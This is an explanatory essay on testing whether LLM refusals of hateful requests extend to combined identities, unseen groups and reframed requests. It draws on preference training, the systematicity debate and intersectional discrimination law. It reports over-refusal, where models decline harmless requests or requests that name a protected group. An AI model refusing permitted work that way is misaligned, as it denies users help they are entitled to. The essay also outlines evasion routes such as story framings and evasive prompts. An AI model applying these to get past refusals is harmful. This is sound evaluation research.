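# Whether refusals learned for single groups extend to combined identities, unseen groups and new framings

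## How refusals are trained and what it means for them to compose

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a large body of human writing, some of it hateful, and nothing at that stage stops it from continuing an insult as readily as any other text. Developers then train it further to answer requests as a chat assistant. Some of that later training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a post that degrades a religious minority.

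Most of the training examples for hateful content name one group at a time. An attribute here means a dimension of identity, such as religion, gender or nationality, and a group is one value of an attribute, such as Sikhs, women or Mexicans. But people have all their attributes at once, and users word their requests differently from the training examples. Does a model that declines to mock women and to mock Mexicans also decline to mock Mexican women? Does it decline to mock a group that no training example mentioned, or to write the same mockery as a line in a short story?

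### Supervised examples and preference pairs

Refusal training uses examples or preferences to teach a model to decline harmful requests. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers pair requests with the replies they want and adjust the model to make those replies likely. Relatively few examples can be enough. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 800 illegal instructions, each with a direct refusal, and 2,500 ordinary requests, each with a helpful answer. The model then did well at refusing plainly worded harmful requests from two other collections.

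Without helpful examples in the training data, models can learn to refuse harmless requests too. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) left them out as a diagnostic, and ALLaM, Fanar and Llama models were refusing over 80% of harmless requests by the tenth training step, and two Qwen models by the thirtieth. Mixing helpful examples back in, in proportions that varied by model, made the models treat harmful and harmless requests differently again. A subtler problem is that refused examples usually differ from answered ones in other ways besides harm, and a model could learn to refuse on that basis. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a recipe for multilingual safety training, adds short harmless requests beginning "Write..." or "Explain..." because short requests in the safety data would otherwise come almost only with refusals, and a model could learn to refuse short instructions.

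Preference training comes next. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Suppose the prompt asks for a joke that makes Sikhs look foolish. The preferred reply declines to make fun of a religious group and offers a joke about airport queues, while the other reply tells the joke about Sikhs. People may supply the labels, as in Anthropic's public dataset HH-RLHF, where human annotators chose between two replies from an undisclosed model (*AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025). Developers also construct pairs themselves. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes pairing a refusal with the model's own answer and compares two sources of refusals. Refusals written by people raised the refusal rate and caused the model to forget other skills, while refusals the model wrote when instructed to do so had neither effect.

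A common method for learning from such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) sets out compactly. It starts from a frozen copy of the supervised model, the reference. For a prompt x and a reply y, it defines a score

r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, π_ref(y|x) is the reference's probability for it, and β controls how far the two may drift apart. The loss for one pair is

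−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, less preferred) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both scores are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the joke, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

This formula makes one reply more probable than another after a given prompt. It does not refer to harm or to groups, and it does not determine what the model will carry over to other prompts. Safety examples are also a minority of the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tabulates the training mix of Olmo 3, an open model, in which three safety datasets supply roughly 110,000 of 2.1 million supervised examples and 27,000 of 150,000 preference pairs.

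### Refusal, partial refusal and compliance

A full refusal supplies none of the harmful content, whether or not it gives reasons or offers something else. Compliance supplies what the user asked for, even if it includes a warning. Partial refusal covers the replies in between, as when the model declines to mock Sikhs but then offers a "gentle" joke about them. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) splits these in-between replies into partial refusal and partial compliance, then merges the four classes into two for its main analysis. How the classes are merged determines whether the gentle joke counts as a success or a failure, so researchers should decide this before the test.

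Refusals from older models were easy to classify. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, and 72% of them had identical wording. Newer models give more varied refusals, with reasons, partly by design. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced the choice between complying and refusing with three modes for GPT-5: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general where detail would be dangerous, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model tries out replies and a scoring system rewards them, each reply's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe reply therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, while a refusal can still get a substantial reward if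 it helps the user. A test that searches for "I'm sorry" will miss many refusals from a model trained this way.

### Three ways in which a request can be new

A model might be trained to decline an insulting joke about women and an insulting joke about Mexicans. A new request can change the target, meaning the group it asks the model to attack, to a combined identity such as Mexican women or to a group that wasn't in the training examples. It can also keep the same target and change the wording.

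- **New combination.** The user asks for the joke about Mexican women. Both groups are familiar from training, their conjunction is not. People defined by two or more attributes at once form a combined group.
- **New group.** The user asks for the joke about Mandaeans, a small religious community from Iraq and Iran whom no training example mentioned.
- **New framing.** The user asks for a short story in which a guest at a party tells the joke about women. Framing is the form in which a request arrives: a direct order, a story, an analytical exercise.

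Combined identities, unseen groups and new framings are new only relative to the refusal training. The model's pretraining data almost certainly included text about Mexican women, and probably about Mandaeans, but no example in the refusal training paired these targets, or the new forms of request, with a refusal.

Framing can change whether a model refuses, even when the request involves no group. Yuan and colleagues show that o3, an OpenAI model with the older refusal training, fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but flatly refused when asked for the same information more bluntly.

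### The argument from systematicity

Compositional generalization means responding correctly to new combinations of familiar parts. The classic argument over whether neural networks can do this dates from 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, attacked connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units with weighted connections. Today's language models are networks of this general kind.

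Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from the fact that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They named this property systematicity and contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book, where a traveller can memorise one phrase without knowing any of the others. Systematicity is expected if the mind reuses the parts of sentences and thoughts, but unexplained if each sentence is an unanalysed whole. A connectionist network may represent the parts, but its design doesn't require it to, so the design doesn't explain why the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand the other.

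Connectionists had several answers. According to the encyclopedia, David Chalmers objected that the argument would imply that human thought could not be systematic either, because the brain is itself a neural network. Others pointed out that a symbolic program can also be written to handle one sentence and fail on the other. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the strongest form of this point, Kenneth Aizawa's argument that representations built from parts do not guarantee systematic behaviour.

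The most relevant reply for refusals is that a network can learn to be systematic if its training requires it. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on many small invented languages. In each language, the network saw a word only on its own and then had to combine it with others. Sampled answers from the best run were correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for people on the same task. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) disagreed in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, finding that the network struggled with rules even slightly outside its training range and behaved unsystematically on many problems inside it.

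They also argue that behaviour is only part of the question. If a language has exactly four sentences, a lookup table of those four handles it perfectly but doesn't explain why all four exist. Someone testing refusals can mostly do without that kind of explanation, but not entirely. A model that refuses for every combined group in a test may have seen all of those groups in training, in which case its perfect score doesn't show how it will respond to a new combination.

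Both camps accept that whether a network becomes systematic depends on how it was built and trained. Ordinary refusal training has little in common with Lake and Baroni's, since it does not drill the model in combining groups. When each training example names only one group, the model has to generalize a good deal to handle combinations. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Robert Hadley distinguished degrees of this ability. The weakest is handling new sequences of words, and a stronger one is handling a word in a position it never occupied in training. A model that has seen "Mexicans" only on its own needs something close to the stronger ability to refuse a harmful request about "Mexican women".

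Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) qualified their claim about systematicity in two ways that also apply well to refusals. They held that grammar is systematic but vocabulary, which people learn word by word, is not. A new group is more like a new word than a new grammatical rule, so a model might combine familiar groups flawlessly and still fail on an unfamiliar one, such as Mandaeans. They also conceded that idioms are exceptions, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help someone understand "kicked the bucket". Similarly, some stereotypes attach to a combined group but to neither of its parts. Discrimination law recognises a parallel in compound discrimination, which may not show on either attribute alone.

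### A notion of harm or a list of groups

A model that declines the joke about women may have learned that replies which demean people for who they are do harm, or it may have learned that certain groups are off limits. Both lessons would fit the training examples equally well, and they would lead to different responses only on requests that the examples did not cover.

| | General notion of harm | List of protected groups |
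|---|---|---|
| New combination | Refuses about as often as for each group alone | Refuses if one listed name is enough to trigger refusal; can fail if the model matches whole phrases |
| New group | Refuses | Complies |
| New framing | Refuses if the reply would be equally harmful | Refuses wherever the listed name still appears, even in some harmless requests |

Only the new group cleanly distinguishes a general notion from a list of names. A list that contains "women" could produce success on Mexican women, so that result is weak evidence for a general notion. Failure on the short story suggests that the model has learned what harmful requests usually look like. It is weak evidence for a list, because the group's name still appears in the story. A model that relies on a list can be recognized by its false refusals, meaning that it declines harmless requests, in this case because they name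 a protected group.

In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) argue that safeguards are group-specific. They tested 14 models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and members of the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families) on 43,961 deliberately evasive hateful requests about 16 groups. Within a single model, the defence rate, which is the share of these requests that received a safe response, differed by up to 42% depending on the group targeted. A general notion of harm that worked well should not produce such gaps. But the prompts for each group were developed from hateful statements about that group, so the attacks differed in content as well as target, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers also found that further preference training of a model with about one billion parameters improved its defences for groups absent from that training, which could not happen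 if the model relied only on a list of groups.

There is separate evidence that refusals can depend on surface words. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned several base models on 256 safety examples and varied only the form of the refusals. When the refusals had a stock apology before the explanation, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the questions in a set that sound dangerous but are not, like "How do I blow up a balloon?" With the explanation alone, it answered 71%, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The triggers were words like "blow up", so extending the result to names of groups is an extrapolation, though not a large one.

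The two hypotheses may also both be partly right. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful prompts with their activity on closely matched harmless ones. This gave a direction in each model for harm in general and one for each of 11 categories of harm. They then removed the part of each category's direction that lay along the general one. In all three models, adding what remained for hate, harassment and violence to the activity on harmless prompts made the model more likely to judge them harmful. This should not have happened if the general direction were the only signal of harm. The study puts all hate in one category, so the result cannot show whether the models have separate signals for hate against women and hate against Sikhs.

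Recognising harm also did not always lead to refusal. In the Qwen model, the same intervention raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but produced refusals in only 1.0% of cases. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap using a different method. Their refusal-trained Llama model often complied with harmful requests in unfamiliar framings when it gave a single answer, as it normally would to a user. When they sampled 128 answers and scored the model on the best one, the attacks' success rate fell by 60% on average. A model that correctly labels a joke about Mandaeans as hateful may still write it on request, so testing for refusal requires asking the model to write the joke.

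## Deciding how combined groups should be treated: the law of compound discrimination

Suppose a model declines 95% of insulting requests about women, 95% of those about Mexicans and 80% of those about Mexican women. This counts as a failure only if a combined group should get at least as much protection as its parts. A tester has to settle on such a standard before running the test, and decide which groups to compare.

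American courts have faced the same problem since the 1970s, mostly under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". A worker can allege disparate treatment, where the employer treated her worse because of one of these attributes, or disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harmed her group much more than others, whatever the employer intended. Either way, she usually needs a comparison with other workers. This law does not govern a chatbot's refusals, and an insult is not an employment decision, but the courts tried several ways of comparing a combined group with others, and it is fairly easy to see what each one missed.

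### DeGraffenreid: one attribute at a time

Before 1970 the General Motors plant in St. Louis employed one Black woman, a janitor. None of the women who made seats and upholstery there were Black. The company hired six Black women as production workers in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, according to the Eighth Circuit's 1977 appeal ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*. In January 1974, during a recession, the company cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 under a "last hired-first fired" agreement with the union. The layoffs reached workers hired as far back as May 1968, so they included every Black woman in production.

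Five of the women sued specifically as Black women, arguing that the seniority rule perpetuated the earlier exclusion. In 1976 the trial court refused to consider the claim in that form. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) quotes its reasons. The judge could find no earlier decision that treated Black women as a protected class, and thought that combining two remedies would create a "super-remedy" that the drafters of the statute never intended. The judge also warned that creating new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", would open "the hackneyed Pandora's box". The women could sue over race, over sex, or over either one in the alternative, but not over the two together.

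The court relied, for the sex claim, on the fact that General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act, but those women were white. Comparing women with men cannot reveal that an employer hires white women and turns Black women away. The court made no comparison for the race claim. It accepted that the claim was viable but wanted to merge it with another suit against the company, and dismissed it when the judge in that suit refused.

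On appeal, the Eighth Circuit upheld part of the result for other reasons, after two new Supreme Court decisions, and sent part of the case back. The judges wrote that they did not "subscribe entirely" to the trial court's reasoning, so the super-remedy argument has less authority than its fame suggests. Later accounts tend to overstate the appeals court's support for that reasoning. For example, *Lam's Legacy*, a law review note on how courts have treated combined claims, reports that the Eighth Circuit affirmed the holding that Black women were not a special class.

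### Jefferies and the "sex-plus" doctrine

Another appeals court took the opposite view in 1980. Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, worked for a community agency in Harris County, Texas, and applied for several promotions. Her undisputed testimony was that every job went to a man or a non-Black woman. The trial court rejected her race claim because the last promotion went to a Black man, and her sex claim partly because women held 16 of the agency's 36 supervisory posts. An employer who promoted Black men and white women but never a Black woman would also have passed both tests.

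Judge Randall's opinion (1980) in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* counted Black men and white women as people outside Jefferies's class, so the agency could no longer defend itself by showing that it treated them fairly. The majority noted that Title VII joins its list of attributes with "or", which they took to mean any or all of them, and that the House of Representatives had refused to add "solely" before "sex".

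They also relied on a line of cases known as "sex-plus", in which an employer penalises women who have another characteristic. The line began when the manufacturer Martin Marietta refused to consider women with preschool children for a job that was open to men with preschool children. The company seemed to have a strong statistical defence, because women were 70 to 75% of the applicants and 75 to 80% of those hired (Kotkin 2009, *Diversity and Discrimination*). The Supreme Court still held in 1971 that the company could not have one policy for mothers and another for fathers unless the job itself required it. The *Jefferies* majority thought it would be absurd for the law to protect women with small children but not Black women.

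Randall wrote the opinion but disagreed with her colleagues on this part, and her objection is a good one. In the sex-plus cases the second factor was neutral, so comparing mothers with fathers isolated the effect of sex. Those cases do not settle whether evidence about white women and Black men is relevant when both factors are protected attributes. *Lam's Legacy* adds that the doctrine treats race as secondary, a qualification on being a woman.

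When the case went back, Jefferies lost because the trial court believed the agency's evidence that the man it promoted was better qualified, and the appeals court let that stand. The new comparison allowed courts to recognise discrimination against Black women alone, but they still needed other evidence to detect it, because one plaintiff and one vacancy leave too many other explanations open. Detecting unequal treatment is easier for testers because they can send a model two requests that are identical except for the target, whereas no two job candidates are identical except for race and sex.

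### Payne and Moore: who may speak for whom

In *DeGraffenreid*, the court ruled that Black women could not have a claim of their own. In two later cases, the courts accepted that Black women could have such a claim, but used this against them.

Travenol Laboratories ran a pharmaceutical plant in Cleveland, Mississippi. Workers on its assembly line either filled and capped bottles or moved materials. Neither job needed special skills, but moving materials paid considerably better, and until 1968 the company had the state employment service send only men for that job and only women for bottling. The company employed no Black workers until 1964 or 1965, when the Navy pressed it to hire them. The Fifth Circuit (1982) reviewed the case, *Payne v. Travenol*, after a decade of litigation. Willie Mae Payne and two others had sued on behalf of all Black employees and applicants. After the only Black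 man among them withdrew and the women added a claim of sex discrimination, the trial judge removed Black men from the class, reasoning that proof that men had been getting the better jobs would damage men's interests.

The appeals court agreed that this conflict was real but warned judges not to assume one whenever a Black woman seeks to represent all Black workers. If an employer favours white men over everyone else, the excluded groups have no inherent conflict with one another. Crenshaw points out that the trial court found extensive race discrimination at the plant, yet Black men got no share in the remedy. Because the court compared women with men, it focused on the conflicting interests among Black workers and overlooked the injury they shared.

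*Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* concerned a claim of disparate impact, so statistics were central to it. Tommie Moore, a Black woman, alleged that the company kept Black women out of its senior craft and supervisory jobs. Judge Choy's opinion (1983) breaks down the workforce by race and sex. In June 1979 the top six labour grades contained 427 men and eight women, none of them Black, although Black women were 5.95% of the workers in the bargaining unit. Moore wanted to represent all women at the company, but the court refused because her complaint to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged discrimination against her as a Black woman, not simply as a woman.

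That left the plaintiff with figures on Black women only. The court then narrowed these to Black women it considered qualified. According to Crenshaw, it added that promoting two Black women to supervisor would have produced the expected number, so it could not infer discrimination. The judges had a legitimate worry that a plaintiff who does not share other people's complaint may lose their case for them. But because the court compared Black women's share of the senior jobs only with their share of qualified workers, it could not detect a barrier to women in general, even though it had a table showing that men held 98% of the top-grade jobs.

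### Crenshaw's four kinds of harm

Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who coined the term intersectionality, based her 1989 argument on *DeGraffenreid*, *Moore* and *Payne*. She recognised that her criticisms might seem inconsistent, because she faulted one court for refusing to see that Black women's experience can differ from white women's, and others for treating it as so different that Black women could not represent anyone else. She argued that both mistakes come from a "single-axis framework", in which race discrimination means what happens to Black men and sex discrimination means what happens to white women. Black women are then protected only to the extent that their experience matches that of one group or the other.

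She compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a person standing in the middle can be hit by a car from any direction, and sometimes by cars from several. A court that first demands to know whether race or sex was responsible is like someone who won't call an ambulance until the police have identified the driver. She distinguishes four ways in which Black women may suffer discrimination: much as white women do, much as Black men do, through the combined effects of both, or specifically as Black women, which she describes as "not the sum of race and sex discrimination".

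The same four patterns could appear in refusals. The rates below are invented examples of how often a model might decline the same insulting request about each group.

| Black women are less protected | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As women | 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| As Black people | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| By both together | 90% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
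| Specifically as Black women | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% |

A tester who measures only Black women would see a low number each time and could not tell which pattern produced it, while one who measures only white women and Black men would miss the harm specific to Black women. Telling the patterns apart requires measuring all four groups. The distinction also matters for repairing the model, since more training examples about women in general might help in the first case and do nothing in the last. *Lam's Legacy* quotes the legal scholar Kathryn Abrams, who noticed that *Jefferies* never settled whether discrimination against Black women is distinct because there is more of it or because it is a different kind. The table shows both possibilities.

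### A worked example

Hiring figures can pass a check on each attribute and still conceal a large gap. Imagine an employer with 1,000 applicants:

| | Selected | Applicants | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 160 | 400 | 40% |
| White women | 160 | 400 | 40% |
| Black men | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Black women | 24 | 100 | 24% |

US agencies have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths test. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, they treat that as evidence of adverse impact.

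The employer selected 210 of 500 men, or 42%, and 184 of 500 women, or 36.8%. The ratio is 36.8 / 42 = 0.88, which passes. By race, it selected 320 of 800 white applicants, or 40%, and 74 of 200 Black applicants, or 37%. The ratio is 37 / 40 = 0.93, which also passes. But the employer selected 24% of Black women and 40% of white men, and that ratio is 24 / 40 = 0.60, which fails. The ratio falls to 0.48 if Black women are compared with Black men, who have the highest selection rate in the table.

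The gap disappears for a different reason in each check. Among women, white applicants outnumber Black applicants by four to one, so their 40% dominates the average. Among Black applicants, there are as many men as women, but the men did unusually well and made up for most of the women's shortfall. Larger samples would not help, because multiplying every number by ten leaves the ratios unchanged.

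This is the last of Crenshaw's patterns in an extreme form. White women did as well as white men, and Black men did better, so we could not infer from the treatment of white women and Black men what happened to Black women. An overall refusal rate for "women" can hide a similar gap if most of the test requests about women do not mention race.

### Lam: against deducing the whole from the parts

The clearest judicial statement of Crenshaw's point came in 1994, in the case of Maivan Lam, a law graduate of Vietnamese descent who had applied to direct the Pacific Asian legal studies programme at the University of Hawaii's law school. The chair of the appointments committee ranked her in the top two of about 100 applicants. A new chair, whom the court calls Professor A., then took over and told colleagues that Lam was unfit to teach anywhere on campus. One colleague testified that he was biased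 against women and Asians. The faculty eventually cancelled the search.

The trial court dismissed her claim over that search without a trial, partly because the law school had looked favourably on an Asian man and a white woman. The court took this as a sign that the school was not biased against Asians or women. Judge Reinhardt, writing for the appeals court, objected that this gave racism and sexism "almost mathematical treatment", with Asian men as the model victims of racism and white women as the model victims of sexism. Asian women face stereotypes that Asian men and white women do not. Even good treatment of other Asian women would not necessarily have defeated Lam's claim.

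Reinhardt rejected inferring how the school treated Asian women from how it treated Asian men and white women. His argument does not require testers to avoid mathematics, which they could hardly do. Measuring the treatment of Asian women directly is consistent with his opinion, but inferring it from two separate scores in a safety report repeats the trial court's mistake.

The appeals court looked mainly at what the decision-makers had said and done, and less at who got the job. That approach can expose a prejudice that hiring figures conceal, but only if someone voices it. In 1994 Reinhardt's court expressed no view on whether unfair treatment of white women can help an Asian woman who sues, if fair treatment of them does not help the employer. Kotkin reports that when the case came back in 1998, the court ordered a new trial because the judge had excluded testimony about remarks on women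 in general. This makes sense in Crenshaw's terms, since an Asian woman may suffer discrimination simply as a woman.

*Lam's Legacy* examined how courts in the same circuit used the decision over the next thirty years and concluded that they had developed it very little and often disobeyed it. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether Title VII allows such claims, though the EEOC says in its guidance that it does.

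### Do subgroups multiply without end?

The judge in *DeGraffenreid* was right that combining attributes produces many new groups. Five attributes with four groups each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations that specify all five attributes. The total rises to 3,124 if we also count groups that leave some attributes unspecified, such as "Sikh women" of any nationality.

A court in Washington repeated the worry in 1986, in *Judge v. Marsh*. It accepted *Jefferies* in principle but feared that the reasoning would turn discrimination law into a "many-headed Hydra", so it limited such claims to one protected attribute plus one other. Kotkin calls the limit arbitrary, and it is hard to see what principle supports it. Lam's claim involved race, sex and national origin, which is one more attribute than the limit allows.

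A better reply is that protecting every combination does not require anyone to list them, because each plaintiff brings one combination and has to prove one case. The ban on religious discrimination is workable even though there are thousands of religions. Denying the claim would also let an employer exclude Black women completely without breaking the law, as long as it hired enough Black men and white women. The *Jefferies* majority was unwilling to accept that result.

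The objection is stronger when it concerns proof. Narrower groups have fewer members, and Moore's case shows how quickly they become too small for useful statistics. Kotkin proposes drawing comparisons, statistics and anecdotes from a wider pool as the identity gets more specific, and adding expert testimony about the particular stereotypes that people with that combined identity face.

Courts can wait for a plaintiff, but whoever builds a test must choose the combinations in advance and will leave most of them out. The standard for how combined groups should be treated can still cover every combination, while the test covers perhaps thirty, chosen because people direct hatred at those groups or hold a distinct stereotype about them. A good score then supports a claim about those thirty, and about the rest only to the extent that the thirty resemble them.

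### How often combined claims succeed

Kotkin studied whether plaintiffs who allege several kinds of discrimination do worse than others. She found 26 federal decisions from two New York districts between June 2006 and June 2007 in which an employer asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, against claims of race and sex or age and sex discrimination. Employers won outright in 22 and defeated all but one claim in three more, a success rate of 96%. The Federal Judicial Center found that employers won such motions at least in part 73% of the time in employment discrimination cases across the country.

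The figure for courts in the same region was 76%, which is a fairer comparison. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because employers with a true success rate of 76% would win at least 25 of 26 cases less than 1% of the time. The comparison figures also cover all kinds of employment discrimination cases, and 58% of the cases in another sample that Kotkin cites contained more than one claim. The gap between multiple and single claims may therefore be wider than the difference between these figures.

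But a case with multiple claims is not necessarily intersectional. A worker who alleges discrimination because of her age or, failing that, her sex makes two separate claims, while one who alleges discrimination against older women makes a combined, or intersectional, claim. Kotkin's sample includes both kinds, and she says that too many plaintiffs bring several claims without a theory connecting them. *Lam's Legacy* gives 96% as the rate at which workers lose when they allege intersectional discrimination, but Kotkin's data cannot establish that rate.

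Weaker cases probably explain part of the gap. The EEOC's intake form had boxes for attributes such as race, sex and age, and a worker with no lawyer and no knowledge of how the employer reached its decision had good reason to tick every box that described her. Kotkin thinks judges' suspicion of people who allege many things at once also contributes to the gap. Her data can't be used to separate the two explanations, because that would require comparing cases of similar strength that differ only in the number of attributes.

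### What legislatures have done

Some lawmakers have acted without waiting for the courts. California's SB 1137, in force since January 2025, amended the state's civil rights statutes to cover discrimination based on any combination of protected characteristics, with no limit on their number.

Britain passed a narrower rule much earlier. Section 14 of the Equality Act 2010 covers direct discrimination because of two characteristics together, and the claimant does not have to show discrimination on each one separately. This would address almost exactly the problem in *DeGraffenreid*. However, the government announced in 2011 that it would not bring the section into force, and the section still had no legal effect in 2025.

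The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, such as ethnic origin or disability. Under the directive, this definition does not require employers to gather data on any ground other than sex. An employer could therefore meet all its reporting duties without finding out that it underpays Black women in particular.

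New York City's rule for automated hiring tools comes closest to what a tester of language models needs. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a requirement that employers get an independent bias audit before using such a tool. The auditor must calculate selection rates for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divide each rate by the highest one. In the worked example, Black women would have a ratio of 0.48. But the rule sets no pass mark, so the audit requirement would not stop an employer from using a tool with that ratio. The auditor may also leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, but the smallest combined groups are the most likely to be left out.

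### Should protection be symmetric?

This leaves open whether Mexican women should get the same protection as white men, or more. Legal theorists disagree about a more general version of the question. On the anticlassification view, discrimination is wrong because it treats people worse for their race, sex or other protected attribute, and it is equally wrong whoever they are. On the antisubordination view, discrimination is wrong because it keeps a lower-status group down, so the same act can be worse when it affects a group with a history of exclusion. Crenshaw's argument is closer to the antisubordination view, since she wants the law to start with people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once.

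In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court treated majority and minority groups alike, at least on the burden of proof. Marlean Ames claimed that the department had discriminated against her because she is heterosexual. The appeals court required her, as a member of a majority group, to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. Four other circuits had imposed or suggested a similarly heavier burden, according to Dechert's *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Heightened Pleading Requirements for “Majority Group” Discrimination Claims*. The justices rejected the requirement 9–0. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Congress protected every "individual" and "left no room for courts to impose special requirements on majority-group plaintiffs alone", PBS reported.

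The ruling only gives Ames the same starting point as other plaintiffs; it does not decide whether her employer discriminated against her. Bloomberg Law's *Despite Unanimous Ruling, Court Appears Split on Discrimination* (2025) predicts little effect on most cases, but says the message will discourage people who regard discrimination against minorities as the special problem. The ruling's emphasis on individuals arguably helps combined claims, because there is no obvious reason for a statute that protects each individual to protect her one attribute at a time, though the Court did not address that point.

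Suppose a model declines 90% of insulting requests about Mexican women and 60% of equally insulting requests about white men. This gap is a defect on the anticlassification view, but on the antisubordination view it may be acceptable, or even intended, if mockery of Mexican women does more damage. Developers take a position on this whether or not they publish it, so a tester should find out which view a model is meant to follow, or score the model under both.

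Under both views, a model fails if it protects women and Mexicans but not Mexican women. A tester can therefore compare each combined group with groups that share one of its attributes, such as white women and Mexican men, and count it as a failure if the model protects the combined group less than both. This test doesn't require choosing between the views. Under either view, more refusals are not always better. A model that refuses to write a birthday poem for a Mexican woman but writes one for anyone else treats her worse, even if the refusal was meant to protect her.

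## Predicting refusals for an unseen combination

Comparing a model's refusal rates for Mexican women with its rates for white women and Mexican men shows whether it has failed, but not what to expect before the test or why a failure happened. For that, testers need a rule that predicts the refusal rate for people who belong to two groups from the rates for each group. The right rule depends partly on the request, because some requests are equally harmful whichever group they name, while the harm in others depends entirely on the group.

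### Invariance and interaction

The same crude insult can often be aimed at any group. Replacing "Sikhs" with "Mexicans" in a request for such an insult leaves the request equally harmful, so a model should refuse both versions equally often. Researchers call this property invariance. By the same reasoning, the refusal rate should not change when the request names a combination of two groups.

Other content is harmful only when it is about particular people, as with a stereotype specific to Black women. To handle such content well, a model has to respond to the combination itself, as well as to race and gender separately. This additional response is called an interaction, which is the difference between the response to a combination and the sum of the separate effects of its parts.

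Demanding invariance everywhere would therefore be a mistake. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), a study of programs that label comments as toxic, gives the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult online, so requiring a program to score both alike could harm the more vulnerable group. The study requires equal scores only for pairs of sentences that should have the same label.

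A stereotype is an interaction between a group and a trait, so comparing only the groups can mislead. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, found that such comparisons gave contradictory answers for 17–30% of stereotypes across nine model configurations and four languages. For example, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave "are good at math" a higher probability after "Girls" than after "Boys", by 0.33 in log-probability per token, but it also gave "are bad at math" a higher probability after "Girls", by 0.48. The first gap alone would suggest a bias in favour of girls, and the second a bias against them. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 0.15 in the direction of the stereotype that boys are better at math.

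The same subtraction works for refusals. Suppose a model refuses a request more often when it is about Black women than when it is about Black men. If the gap between white women and white men is just as large, the model is responding to gender. Race and gender interact only if the two gaps differ.

### Four rules for a combined group

Refusal rates are awkward to add because they can't exceed 100%. Statisticians usually convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share refused divided by the share answered, which have no upper limit. A refusal rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1.0 and 82% has 1.5.

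In a hypothetical example, a model declines a borderline joke about white men half the time, so the baseline log-odds of refusal are 0. Changing the target to Mexican men adds 1.5, and changing it to white women adds 1.0. What should we expect for Mexican women?

| Rule | Calculation | Log-odds | Predicted refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.5 + 1.0 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Maximum | the larger of 1.5 and 1.0 | 1.5 | 82% |
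| Average | (1.5 + 1.0) / 2 | 1.25 | 78% |
| Sum plus interaction | 1.5 + 1.0 − 2.0 | 0.5 | 62% |

Adding percentage points instead would predict 50 + 32 + 23 = 105%, which is impossible.

The sum is the additive prediction, and it suits a model that treats each name as separate evidence that a request is hateful. The maximum suits a model with something like a list of protected groups, which reacts to the most strongly protected name and ignores the rest. Under the average, one name dilutes the other. The last rule can fit any result because its interaction can take any value, and the −2.0 in the table was chosen only for the example. The rule makes a prediction only if something other than the result determines the size of the interaction.

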